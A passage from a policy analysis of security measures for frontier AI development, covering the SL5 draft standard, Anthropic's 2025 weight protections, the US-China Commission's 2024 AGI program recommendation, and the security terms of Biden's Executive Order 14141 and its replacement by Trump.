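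The draft sorts staff into five tiers. Everyone would fill out a private version of the government's security-clearance questionnaire, and the company would repeat the screening every 13 to 18 months, most often for the most sensitive jobs. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. People in that tier would also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

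For hardware, the company would keep an inventory of its suppliers, extend its security requirements to their subcontractors, and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays. It would also test a sample of AI chips to check that their security features work. Sampling is likely to catch a design flaw that affects every chip but likely to miss a few altered ones. If an attacker altered 10 chips in a shipment of 100,000 and the company tested 1,000 at random, it would have about a 90% chance of missing all 10. Thiergart and colleagues warn that tampering during manufacturing can bypass every other protection.

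### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they aren't sure it is good enough against a state attacker. A private investigator can use only lawfully accessible sources, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. The rule that two people must be present partly makes up for these limits, though a state with $1 billion could try to recruit both people.

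They also ask whether letting a company certify its own building provides any assurance. The person who signs off would work for an employer that wants to start training as soon as possible. RAND didn't consider government accreditation necessary for SL5 either, but it advised consulting the government on the full specifications.

They also do not know whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If none can, large transfers between sites would have to be made on encrypted drives. The bandwidth cap already requires this for transfers between enclaves.

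That could rule out training one model across several sites. The sites would have to exchange corrections for every number in the model, so a full exchange would be roughly as large as the weights. For the one-terabyte model, a single exchange at 1 megabit per second would take 93 days, and standard training needs one after every batch of data. Sending a terabyte drive by courier every day would be 93 times faster, but still far too slow for standard training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that daily deliveries might work for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, but they call the idea speculative.

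If training can't be split between locations, the national project's most secure cluster has to be a single enormous site, which creates power supply problems and exposes it to sabotage.

### What only the government can provide

Gekker and colleagues argue for government help partly because the government has powers that companies lack. It can impose sanctions on a state that steals a company's weights, and it can draw on classified intelligence about who is planning to try. But in early 2026 no office was responsible for extending US deterrence policy to attacks on AI. Gekker and colleagues also want government support for vetting people with access to sensitive AI systems. Their experts put this among the ten most cost-effective measures, though not among the ten most important.

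The SL5 draft adds some equipment to the list. Only the government and its contractors can get encryption devices that the NSA certifies to a higher standard than the draft requires, or chips from trusted factories through a Pentagon program. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think some measures in their top two levels may be impossible without government help.

None of this requires the government to run the training. For example, a company could get the better encryption devices by becoming a government contractor.

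The cost of these measures is much less clear. The SL5 draft contains no cost estimate, and the $1 billion in the definition of SL5 is the attacker's budget. Gekker and colleagues rank measures by cost-effectiveness, but they count effort and difficulty as costs as well as money. RAND gives staffing figures for the lower levels. At SL3, the security team would have at least two dozen people or 5% of the company, whichever is larger, and at SL4 it would have about 100 or more.

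Slower research may well be a bigger drawback of these standards than the expense of guards and walls. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the model weights, while others thought such a low limit was unnecessary or unworkable.

### Security at Anthropic in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 controls protecting the weights of its new model, Claude Opus 4. Two people had to authorize access to the weights, and employees' computers could run only approved software. The company had also begun to limit outgoing data, but these preliminary limits relied partly on detecting and blocking unusual traffic, whereas the SL5 cap would work without detection. Anthropic hoped to eventually make the limits low enough that a thief would have great difficulty stealing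 the weights before someone noticed. It wrote in its full report that it expected the first version of the measures to have flaws.

The controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. That level of protection is closest to RAND's SL3, two levels below the one in the SL5 draft. Anthropic also said it still needed better protection against sophisticated insiders.

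## The US-China Commission's 2024 Manhattan Project recommendation

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an official advisory body, urged Congress to fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Its goal was as ambitious as Aschenbrenner's, but its recommendation contains none of his security measures.

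### The commission and its powers

Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Michael Kuiken says Congress approved permanent normal trade relations with China but wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch. According to the commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), the law requires it to report each year on how economic ties with China affect US national security, and to recommend laws and other government action where appropriate.

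The Republican and Democratic leaders in the House and Senate each choose three of the 12 commissioners, who serve two-year terms. The commission usually holds six hearings a year, each led by a Republican and a Democrat. Its recommendations are not binding, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that Congress and the executive branch often don't act on them.

The commissioners approved the 2024 report unanimously. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, said they also voted to single out ten of the 32 recommendations as particularly important, including the AGI program. The trade publication MeriTalk called the program the commission's top recommendation, but it is listed first because the commission numbers its recommendations in the order of the report's chapters, not by importance.

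### What the commission asked Congress to do

The full text is in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commission wants Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It then recommends two specific steps:

- Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others", along with funding for them.
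- Congress would direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in defense supply.

The commission defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the best human minds at every task. A system that only equaled the best humans would meet the first requirement but not the second. In the terms used for the earlier proposals, the first requirement describes AGI and the second describes superintelligence, so it isn't clear what the program would have to build to achieve its goal.

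Multiyear purchase contracts matter because Congress normally provides money one year at a time, while a large data center takes longer than that to build and pay off. A company can borrow against a multiyear contract.

### How a DX rating works

The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which rests on the Defense Production Act of 1950. When the Pentagon buys something for an approved program, it can mark the order DO or DX. The supplier generally has to accept a marked order at its normal prices. If it can't deliver everything on time, it has to fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then ordinary ones. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a DX order for a server also gives priority to the order for the server's power supply. The law shields the supplier from damages claims by customers who have to wait.

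For example, suppose a manufacturer can deliver 10,000 AI servers next month. It has already promised 7,000 to ordinary customers and 3,000 to the military under DO orders. The Pentagon then places a DX order for 9,000. The manufacturer has to deliver those 9,000 first and can use the last 1,000 for the DO orders. The other 2,000 DO servers and all 7,000 ordinary ones have to wait.

The Pentagon reserves DX ratings for a short list of programs, such as the Trident nuclear missile. A rating for the whole "AI ecosystem" would be much broader, and it would lose some of its value because one DX order doesn't outrank another. It would also have little force abroad. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's technology chapter, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design. The Pentagon could require Nvidia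 to fill the AGI project's orders first, but it couldn't require a factory in Taiwan to do the same.

A DX rating speeds up the delivery of equipment but does not affect its security. The supplier and chip checks in the SL5 draft would take extra time.

| Fact | The 2024 recommendation |
|---|---|
| Government's role | Fund the program, sign contracts and set supply priorities; nothing on who runs it or owns the result |
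| Facilities covered | None specified |
| Attacker assumed | None; China appears in the report as a competitor in the race |
| Isolation | No requirement |
| Staff | No provisions |
| Binding force | Advice to Congress |
| Money and deadlines | "Associated funding" with no amount; no deadline |

The recommendation's lack of a deadline is unusual for this report. Elsewhere in its list of 32 recommendations, the commission asked for a classified Pentagon report on Chinese military electronics within 60 days and an intelligence assessment of China's war preparations within 180 days. It did not ask for a similar assessment of how well AI companies protect their models.

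### Security in the list and the AI chapter

No recommendation on the list covers protecting model weights, isolating training or vetting the staff of AI companies. The closest is the fifth, which would bar Chinese investors from board seats and from rights to inside information at American companies in strategic technology sectors. The commission argues that this would reduce corporate espionage. It would close one route to a company's plans, but it would not stop an employee with access to the weights from stealing them.

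The third recommendation could also affect data centers. It would restrict or ban some Chinese-controlled energy equipment that allows remote maintenance or monitoring, including transformers and backup batteries for industrial sites. Data centers depend on both, so a ban could make sabotage harder, but like other bans on foreign parts, it would do little to stop someone inside the building.

In the technology chapter, the commission says that Chinese companies and the Chinese state have long sought American technology by both legal and illegal means. On AI computing, however, its concern is that export controls cover the sale of advanced chips, but Chinese companies can still rent them over the internet. One of its examples is iFlytek, a voice recognition company on a US blacklist since 2019, which had been renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips. The commission discusses remedies such as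 making cloud providers check who their foreign customers are. These checks could stop a Chinese company from training its own model on American chips, but they wouldn't stop a spy from copying an American company's model weights, because the spy doesn't need to be a customer.

The commission also discusses the dispute over open models, whose developers publish the weights. Some people worry that these models help Chinese companies catch up, while supporters argue that openness speeds up innovation and makes models easier to check for security flaws. A secure data center can't protect weights that the developer has published.

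The lack of protection for weights fits poorly with the commission's own finding that the United States leads in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. If so, an American AGI program would be the most valuable thing in the field to steal, and the faster it progressed, the more a thief would gain. Most of the earlier advocates build security into their plans for this reason. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the commission had more or less left the details of the project to the executive branch. An agency could therefore follow the recommendation in full with or without strict security terms in the contracts.

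### How far the plan resembles the Manhattan Project

The original Manhattan Project had state control and secrecy, which the recommendation lacks. The Army ran the project, acquired the land and owned the main plants and the bombs. Companies such as DuPont built and operated plants under contract, and the University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos. Officials read the mail at Los Alamos, and most workers across the project knew only what their jobs required.

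Kuiken explained the comparison differently to Axios, saying that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program both consisted of contracts with industry and that an AGI project would work the same way. Contractors did do much of the work on the bomb, but DuPont made plutonium in a government-owned plant and couldn't sell any to other customers. The commission's text allows that arrangement, but it also allows one in which an AI company under contract trains the model in its own data center, keeps the weights and goes on selling access to the public.

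The plan Kuiken describes is therefore closer to Apollo, a public program that relied heavily on private companies. It doesn't require AI companies to merge, as Aschenbrenner expects them to, or researchers to move to a secure site. Very large purchase contracts with several competing companies would also fit the text. *The Washington Times* (2024) reported the plan as a return to the secret wartime project, which it called the "model". That reading is understandable given the name the commission chose.

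### The evidence for a race

The recommendation depends on the claims that being first to AGI would bring a large advantage and that China might get there first. Commissioner Jacob Helberg defended the first claim to Reuters, saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This is a reasonable reading of history, but it applies to many technologies, and it doesn't show that China is trying to build AGI. Helberg was also advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military and might benefit from such a program.

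For the second claim, the commission drew on a February 2024 hearing, consultations with experts and published sources. Commissioners Helberg and Michael Wessel led the hearing, which covered quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI. The hearing record is USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Testimony from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reviewed Chinese investment in AI, the institutions behind it and the obstacles to its growth.

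The commission presents strong evidence that China wants to lead in AI and is spending heavily on it:

- A 2017 government plan aimed to make China a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030.
- State-led investment in the Chinese chip industry had passed $150 billion since 2014, by one estimate.
- China planned to raise its total computing power by about 50% between 2023 and 2025.
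- The government had put about $6.2 billion into a plan to move data centers to western provinces with cheap energy, and other investors had added more than $28 billion.

None of this shows that the Chinese government was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the commission on the day the report came out for calling for a militarized race on very thin evidence. Much of the chapter supports his criticism. The commission describes a Chinese policy of using AI to transform traditional industries, and military applications such as unmanned systems. It also quotes Alibaba's chairman saying that Chinese companies were at least two years behind their American peers, and Baidu's chief executive complaining that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them.

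The commission also makes some basic mistakes. It refers to an OpenAI model called "ChatGPT-3", a name OpenAI never used, and writes that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". These mistakes don't affect the investment figures, but they suggest that nobody with technical expertise checked those passages carefully.

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper published in March, weakens the case further. It repeats the commission's 2024 definition of AGI and contrasts it with "general AI", the term used in China. According to the paper, the American idea is about rivaling human cognition, while the Chinese one focuses on development goals such as raising productivity in factories. If that is right, the two countries may be competing hard for different things. Still, a government can change its goals quickly, and a system built to be useful in every industry might need many of the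 same abilities as AGI.

### The commissioners' answers

Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues. He had argued that they should always expect China's progress to surprise them and shouldn't count on the intelligence agencies to warn them in time. DeepSeek had released R1 shortly before he spoke, which strengthened his case. A few months earlier, the commission had cited estimates that Chinese companies were one or two years behind, but R1 suggested that the gap was much smaller.

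R1 is good evidence that China could compete at the frontier. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, so at least one Chinese company was in the race. But a company with that ambition is not a state program, and Kuiken's argument doesn't really depend on evidence of either. If the United States should assume that China is further along than anyone can see, a lack of evidence can never count against the project. That assumption may be sensible for deciding how closely to watch China, but it is a weaker basis for an expensive race, which could push China into starting the program that the commission fears.

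Asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government have the technology than the Chinese government. His answer assumes that someone would control it. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, thought the Trump administration wasn't completely opposed to regulation, and he was more worried about complacency. None of the commission's 32 recommendations covers safety testing for AI, though one covers safety testing for Chinese consumer products.

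### Congress and the later reports

In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating the report among lawmakers and administration officials, while Congress was mostly busy with a large budget bill. The bill, which became law in July 2025, creates no program to acquire AGI. Starting in July 2027, it does end the tariff exemption for packages worth less than $800, which the commission had also opposed in its 2024 recommendations. But ending the exemption already had many supporters, so its inclusion doesn't prove that the commission had much influence.

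By its next report, the commission had turned to other matters. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal for a single agency that would combine offices from several departments to enforce export controls and sanctions. The list again follows the order of the chapters, so the proposal's place at the top doesn't prove that AGI had become less important to the commissioners.

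By the time of the November 2026 report, Schriver was chair and Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI program, was vice chair. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the main proposals among the report's 30 new recommendations. One would require anyone using Chinese open-weight models for critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data to obtain an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorization. The commission sees these models as a possible risk to data and network security in the United States. The SL5 standard has a different aim, which is to protect American models from theft.

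A 2026 proposal, like the DX rating in the 2024 plan, would give some buyers priority. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale doesn't take up manufacturing capacity the United States needs, including capacity for high-speed memory and advanced packaging. This would favor American buyers in general over Chinese ones, whereas the 2024 plan would have put a government AGI program ahead of every other buyer.

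The commission still believes the United States is ahead. In *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, Stan (2026) quotes its finding that the gap in computing power is "substantial", largely because of US export controls. She adds that the Commerce Department issued rules that same week to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in other countries' data centers. The commission had described this loophole in its 2024 chapter.

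## Security requirements in the January 2025 order on AI data centers at federal sites

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered companies federal land for frontier AI data centers. The companies would have had to meet security standards that covered model weights. President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before the agencies had chosen any developers.

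### The October 2024 memorandum on foreign theft

Biden had already told agencies to act against the theft of AI secrets in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which he signed on October 24, 2024. The public text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes foreign states as almost certainly trying to obtain American AI advances. It lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as methods that competitors have used in the past. The memorandum set three main tasks:

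- Within 90 days, National Security Council staff and ODNI had to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes, so that spy agencies would get better at spotting threats to AI companies and chipmakers.
- Within 180 days, ODNI and other agencies had to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. The agencies then had to reduce those risks.
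- The committee that reviews foreign investments had to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to training methods or to "critical technical artifacts".

Critical technical artifacts are information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model. They include model weights and, in some cases, training data and code. The order also mentions training methods, so it covers more than RAND's 2024 study, which dealt only with weights.

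Agencies were responsible for all these tasks. Companies had no new duty to protect anything, though the government promised them "appropriate" help where necessary. Biden wanted to bring foreign AI experts into the country faster, with suitable vetting, whereas the SL5 draft standard focuses on screening staff more closely.

The 90-day deadline in NSM-25 fell two days after Biden left office. The memorandum has a classified annex, so the public text may not contain all the protective measures. Trump replaced NSM-25 with a new memorandum in June 2026.

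NSM-25 also directed the White House to speed up permits for AI infrastructure. Executive Order 14141 included measures to do this and set conditions for companies.

### Which data centers the order covered

Section 4(a) of the order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the secretaries of defense and energy to each identify, "if possible", at least three sites that they could lease to private companies for a frontier AI data center. The companies would own the buildings and equipment and pay all the costs, including market rent for the land, so the order left the cost of security to them. Harris and Harris, by contrast, wanted the government to pay for security.

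Section 3(m) defines a "frontier AI data center" as one that could be used within a reasonable time to develop a model that roughly matches or beats the state of the art, based on either the model's performance or the computing used to develop it. The threshold therefore rises as models improve. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *Biden's Executive Order On Advancing United States Leadership In AI Infrastructure* (2025), noted that this definition determines which facilities trigger certain security and supply-chain rules.

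Section 3(r) defines "lab-security measures" as steps to detect, prevent or mitigate physical, digital or other threats that could disrupt a data center's operation, compromise the integrity of what it stores, or allow unauthorized access. The definition covers sabotage as well as theft but sets no minimum level of security, so an alarm that detects a break-in and a complete air gap both qualify. Outside the definitions, the term appears only once, in the rules for bidders.

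The secretaries had to look for sites with ten characteristics, most of them about land, electricity and the environment. None concerned how easily guards could defend the site. One was ready access to high-capacity telecommunications networks, which matters much more for a data center that serves customers than for an isolated one. Another was the absence of features that would make the data center interfere with other national security concerns. That requirement would protect a military base hosting a data center, but not the AI model inside the data center.

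### How security enters the bidding, the selection and the lease

Under section 4(e), bidders would submit a plan with proposed lab-security measures, including "personnel and material access requirements". They would have to explain who could enter the data center and what those people could bring in or take out. They could propose government clearances, private background checks or ordinary employee badges. Bidders would have at most 30 days from the opening of bidding to prepare this plan, along with plans for financing, construction, training and labor standards.

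The secretaries would then compare the bids on at least 16 criteria. Section 4(g)(iv) covers the proposed safety and security measures, including cybersecurity, and the bidder's ability to carry them out. The order does not set how much each criterion counts, so a strong bid on energy or financing could make up for weak security. Section 4(g)(vi) also favors bidders that plan to commercialize or deploy what they develop at the site, including model weights, and a company that deploys its weights more widely has more copies to protect.

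The secretaries also had to choose at least one group of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified group applied and the choice served the public interest. This would have helped competition, but smaller companies may struggle to pay for security teams as large as RAND expected at SL4.

The strongest of the three provisions, section 4(h)(iv), covers the leases. It told the secretaries to require adherence to technical standards and guidelines for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These would protect facilities, equipment, data and other property, "including AI model weights", that the company developed, acquired, modified, used or stored at the site or in the course of work there.

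This wording could extend the lease's security requirements beyond the site. If a company trained a model there and then copied the weights to a commercial data center, the copies would still be weights "developed" at the site, so on a natural reading the lease would require the company to protect them too. The list does not include training methods, although "other property" might include trade secrets.

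The Commerce Department, not the company leasing the site, would choose the security standards, acting through NIST and its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. Commerce had to consult the secretaries of defense and energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but none of them had a veto. It would start with "available" standards while the institute developed new security guidelines for training and running frontier AI. The order left open whether a company that signed early would have to follow guidelines published later.

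The standards available at the start were probably inadequate. The options that the Institute for Progress listed included NIST's standard for hardware that protects sensitive data and the high-impact level of FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use. The institute had doubts about existing standards, and it also judged the order's own security requirements insufficient to stop adversaries from stealing important AI technology. The SL5 draft, which deals with that problem directly, came out 14 months after Biden signed the order.

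### Evaluations, investors and government access

Under section 4(h)(v) of the order, the owner or operator of a frontier data center would have to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute to collaborate on research and evaluations assessing the risks of models developed, run or stored at the site. This went further than NSM-25, which had made the institute's testing voluntary. But the order doesn't specify which tests the company must accept or when it must provide the model, and it gives the institute no power to delay a release.

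After the revocation, evaluation again depended on companies' consent. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Section 4(h)(vi) would require lessees to report who was financing or taking part in the data center and the models running there, and to limit the involvement of anyone the secretary of defense or energy objected to on national security grounds. The clause applies to "any person", not just to foreigners or investors, so a secretary could arguably have used it to keep a particular engineer or contractor out of the project. That would be the order's strongest power over staff, but it would work only against people the government already had reason to suspect, whereas the SL5 draft called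 for repeated screening of everyone.

Section 4(h)(vii) would have lessees commit, where appropriate, to giving agencies access to their models for national security work on terms at least as favorable as market rates. Lessees would also cooperate with regular assessments of the models' implications for national security. The government would be a customer and wouldn't own the models or decide what to train. If an agency ran a model on its own classified computers, there would be another copy of the weights to protect.

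The next clause, 4(h)(viii), would require lessees to plan how to offer spare computing power to startups and small firms, with as few barriers to entry as possible. A lessee could put these customers on separate machines, but serving them would make it difficult to air-gap the whole site.

Section 4(h)(x) of the order would require AI developers that own and operate AI data centers at federal sites to buy an appropriate share of their advanced chips from American factories, or to plan how to qualify American-made chips for use. This could reduce the risk of tampering in foreign factories. But because only a share of the chips had to be American-made, an altered chip from elsewhere could still end up in the same cluster.

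### A hypothetical lessee

The table shows what the order would have required of an AI company that won a lease on Energy Department land in June 2025 and planned to train its next frontier model there, assuming the secretary included all the terms.

| Issue | What the company would have to do | Who would decide the details | What it could refuse, unless the lease went further |
|---|---|---|---|
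| Security standards | Follow the standards in the lease | Commerce, after consulting other departments | Stricter measures, such as an air gap |
| Staff | Propose rules on who can enter | Mainly the company | Government clearances for all researchers |
| Investors and other participants | Report them, and limit anyone the secretary objects to | The secretary of energy | Very little, once the secretary objects |
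| Model testing | Sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute | The company and the institute | A delay to the model's release |
| Government use | Offer access where appropriate | The company and the agencies buying access | Free access, or government ownership of the weights |

A company that had not yet signed a lease could avoid all of these conditions by building on private land, even if it trained the same model with the same number of chips. Companies already had that option. Shivaram (2025), in *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*, reported that work in Texas on Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, was well underway before Trump took office.

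It is uncertain how attractive companies would have found federal land. Biden told agencies to prioritize these projects, aiming to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025. However, energy projects on federal land automatically require a federal environmental review, which the Institute for Progress says has slowed such projects substantially. Lessees would also have had to obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour, and the institute thought that relying only on clean energy would put companies at a disadvantage. A company could therefore have turned down a lease because of the electricity terms even if it accepted the security terms.

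The case gets more complicated if the lessee is a cloud company that rents its chips to a separate AI developer. The order defines "non-Federal parties" as companies that sign a contract with the Defense or Energy Department. The cloud company would qualify, but its tenant might not. The cloud company would then have to sign the evaluation agreement for the tenant's model, and its rental contract would need to require the tenant to cooperate.

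The order allowed different companies to own the data center, operate it and work there. Winston & Strawn pointed out that it placed some duties on "AI developers" without defining the term. A careful lease could have solved this problem by requiring the lessee to pass every obligation on to its customers.

Suppose two companies bid for the same site. One proposes an air gap, background checks for all staff and a slow start. The other proposes ordinary commercial security and could begin construction within six months. The secretary could choose either, and the second would better fit the order's timetable.

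### Hardware rules and supply chains

The order's most specific security requirement is in section 4(i), outside the lease terms. The secretary of defense had a year to issue regulations with "heightened safeguards" for computing hardware at frontier AI sites on Defense Department land. The regulations, which the secretary would review every year, had to include appropriate FedRAMP high-impact standards and penalties for violations. The secretary of energy had to impose essentially the same rules on Energy Department sites, as far as the law allowed.

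The FedRAMP high-impact level is a benchmark for protecting highly sensitive unclassified government data in cloud services, but a data center could meet it without an air gap or a hardware limit on outgoing data. The rules were due by January 14, 2026, two weeks after the target date for starting construction, so a company might have had to break ground before it knew them.

The section also appears to cite the wrong provision. It directs the secretary to build on the requirements "established pursuant to" section 4(g)(iv), but that provision is only a selection criterion, and the requirements are in 4(h)(iv). A clause on clean power similarly cites (g)(ii) when it almost certainly should cite (h)(ii). These errors suggest a rushed final edit, but they probably wouldn't have stopped anyone from applying the rules.

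Two other provisions dealt with security more generally. Section 9(f) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to report on supply chain risks to the data center industry, including those in electronics and construction materials. Section 10(a) told the State Department to plan cooperation with allies on AI infrastructure, including better cyber, physical and supply chain protection.

### What the order left to officials

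The clauses on bids, selection and leases do not specify a security level, require an air gap or describe an attacker. The introduction mentions adversaries who might gain access to powerful AI, but that could mean a single hacker or the 1,000 specialists in RAND's definition of SL5. The order is much more exact about energy. Besides the hourly matching of clean power, it sets a goal that a data center at a federal site use less than 1.1 times as much electricity in total as its computers use.

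Most of the security terms also left room for discretion. The secretaries had to include the lease conditions only "to the extent consistent with" their legal powers and with national defense, national security or the public interest, and the rules on bids and selection had similar limits. A secretary could have argued that omitting a security condition served the public interest because the condition would slow down an important project, but could also have used the same wording to demand extensive security measures.

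| Fact | NSM-25 | Executive Order 14141 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Gather intelligence, review foreign investments, help companies | Lease land, choose security standards, buy access to models |
| Facilities covered | None in particular; the AI industry and its supply chain | Frontier AI data centers on Defense and Energy land |
| Attacker assumed | Foreign states and other foreign actors | Adversaries, with no stated skill or budget |
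| Isolation | No requirement in the public text | No requirement |
| Staff | Faster entry for foreign experts, with vetting | Access rules proposed by bidders; limits on people a secretary objects to |
| Binding force | Binds agencies | Binds agencies; would bind companies through leases and regulations |
| Money and deadlines | No funding; main security tasks due in 90 and 180 days | No funding; deadlines and targets from February 2025 to December 2027 |

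The order reflects part of what the advocates wanted. The Institute for Progress later proposed the same basic trade. But even six sites would have been a small part of the industry, and how well they were protected would have depended on standards that nobody had chosen yet.

### What agencies did before the revocation

Trump at first seemed likely to keep the order. On January 20 he repealed Biden's broader AI order of October 2023, but he did not repeal the data center order that week, according to GovCIO Media. He told reporters he would like to see federal land opened for data centers.

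The January 20 repeal of the October 2023 order affected the security terms because Section 4(h)(iv) directed Commerce to draw on guidelines that NIST had developed under that order. NIST's finished work still existed, but NIST was no longer instructed to produce more.

The agencies soon fell behind the timetable.

| Date | What the order required or aimed for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Each department identifies at least three sites | The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites on April 7; the Air Force was studying locations |
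| March 31, 2025 | Bidding opens | The Energy Department was still preparing for future bidding in April |
| June 30, 2025 | The departments announce winners and set lease terms | No winners before the revocation |
| January 1, 2026 | Target for starting construction | Revoked before this date |
| January 14, 2026 | Defense Department issues hardware rules | Revoked before this date |
| December 31, 2027 | Target for full operation | Revoked before this date |

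The Energy Department made the most visible progress. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* asked for ideas on using department land to meet the growing demand for AI infrastructure. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands*, called the request largely consistent with Biden's order. The department kept almost the same schedule, aiming for construction by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. But it no longer insisted on clean energy, even though Trump did not revoke the order until more than three months later.

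Comments were due by May 7 and would help the department choose sites and draft lease terms. Perkins Coie listed security among the details that a later call for bids would have to include, but the order was revoked before the department issued one. The department named four sites on July 24, the day after the revocation, according to Nuclear News' *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (2025).

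The Defense Department's work is harder to connect to Biden's order. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land* reports that the Air Force had been studying locations since early 2025, and credits a January order by Trump. But the words it quotes, about identifying suitable sites on military installations, come from Trump's July order. The January order that told the Pentagon to find sites was Biden's. The Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* cites two Trump orders as the basis for its leasing program and doesn't mention Biden's. The early study may have started under Biden's order, but these sources don't confirm it.

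The Air Force made its first offer of land in October 2025. Breaking Defense called the offer the Defense Department's first concrete step toward carrying out Trump's July order.

### The July 2025 replacement

Trump revoked Biden's order in a single sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on July 23, 2025. The new order still provides for private data centers on federal land but drops the security conditions.

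| Security term | Executive Order 14141 | Executive Order 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Frontier AI data centers on leased Defense or Energy land | AI data centers needing more than 100 megawatts of new power, and other qualifying projects, on federal or private land |
| Bidders' security plans | Required, if the secretaries agree that this serves the public interest | No requirement |
| Choice of developers | Security is one of 16 criteria | No security criterion for developers |
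| Protection of model weights | Leases require standards chosen by Commerce | No provision |
| Protection of hardware | Regulations with FedRAMP high-impact standards and penalties | No provision |
| Model evaluations | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No provision |
| Investors | Reporting, and limits on people the secretaries object to | No provision |
| Government access to models | Lessees offer access where appropriate | No provision |
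| American chips | Developers buy a share or plan to qualify them | No requirement; chip projects can qualify for support |
| Supply chain risks | Report to the president within 180 days | No report |
| Security of the site | Standards for physical security | Military leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations" |

"Force protection" is a military term for keeping troops, bases and equipment safe. The phrase in the last row therefore lets the Pentagon refuse a data center that would endanger a base, but it doesn't require the lessee to protect its model. The new order doesn't specify which attackers to defend against, require isolation or set rules for staff.

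Trump's July 2025 order on data center permitting covers many more facilities than Biden's January order. A project can qualify through its electricity use, at least $500 million in committed investment, its role in protecting national security, or selection by one of four secretaries. The order covers inference (running finished models) as well as training. Including both would have been a good starting point for security rules, since model weights need protection during both.

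In his order, Trump told the Commerce Department to launch financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives, for qualifying projects, and told agencies to speed up permits. The order provides no money and sets no deadline for leases. These benefits can also go to data centers on private land, where Biden's lease terms could not apply. Trump did not ask for the security measures that the Institute for Progress wanted in return for such help.

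Agencies can still put security terms in their leases, and a company that wants to lease a site from the Pentagon may well accept them, but the new order doesn't require agencies to include them. A lease with no protection for model weights would comply with the new order, whereas under Biden's order a secretary would have needed a reason to leave that protection out.

### The reasons each administration gave

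The Biden administration argued that building AI data centers in the United States would help keep powerful systems away from adversaries and avoid dependence on other countries. The White House announcement, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, lists stronger lab security among the obligations that would hold developers accountable, along with clean power, fair wages, American chips and companies paying their own costs. Biden presented these conditions as part of the same plan, saying that the country should not let others build faster or sacrifice its own environmental standards.

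Trump also cited national security, but he connected it with building quickly. His order describes data centers as essential to security, prosperity and scientific leadership, and promises to ease the regulatory burden on them. The announcement, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), complains that Biden's order would have imposed "pages of DEI and climate requirements" on developers. (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.)

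The complaint about climate is accurate, because clean energy takes up a large part of Biden's order. The complaint about DEI has less support in the text. The order contains no diversity rules for hiring, and its closest provisions concern wages, small firms, consultation with tribes and the health of nearby communities.

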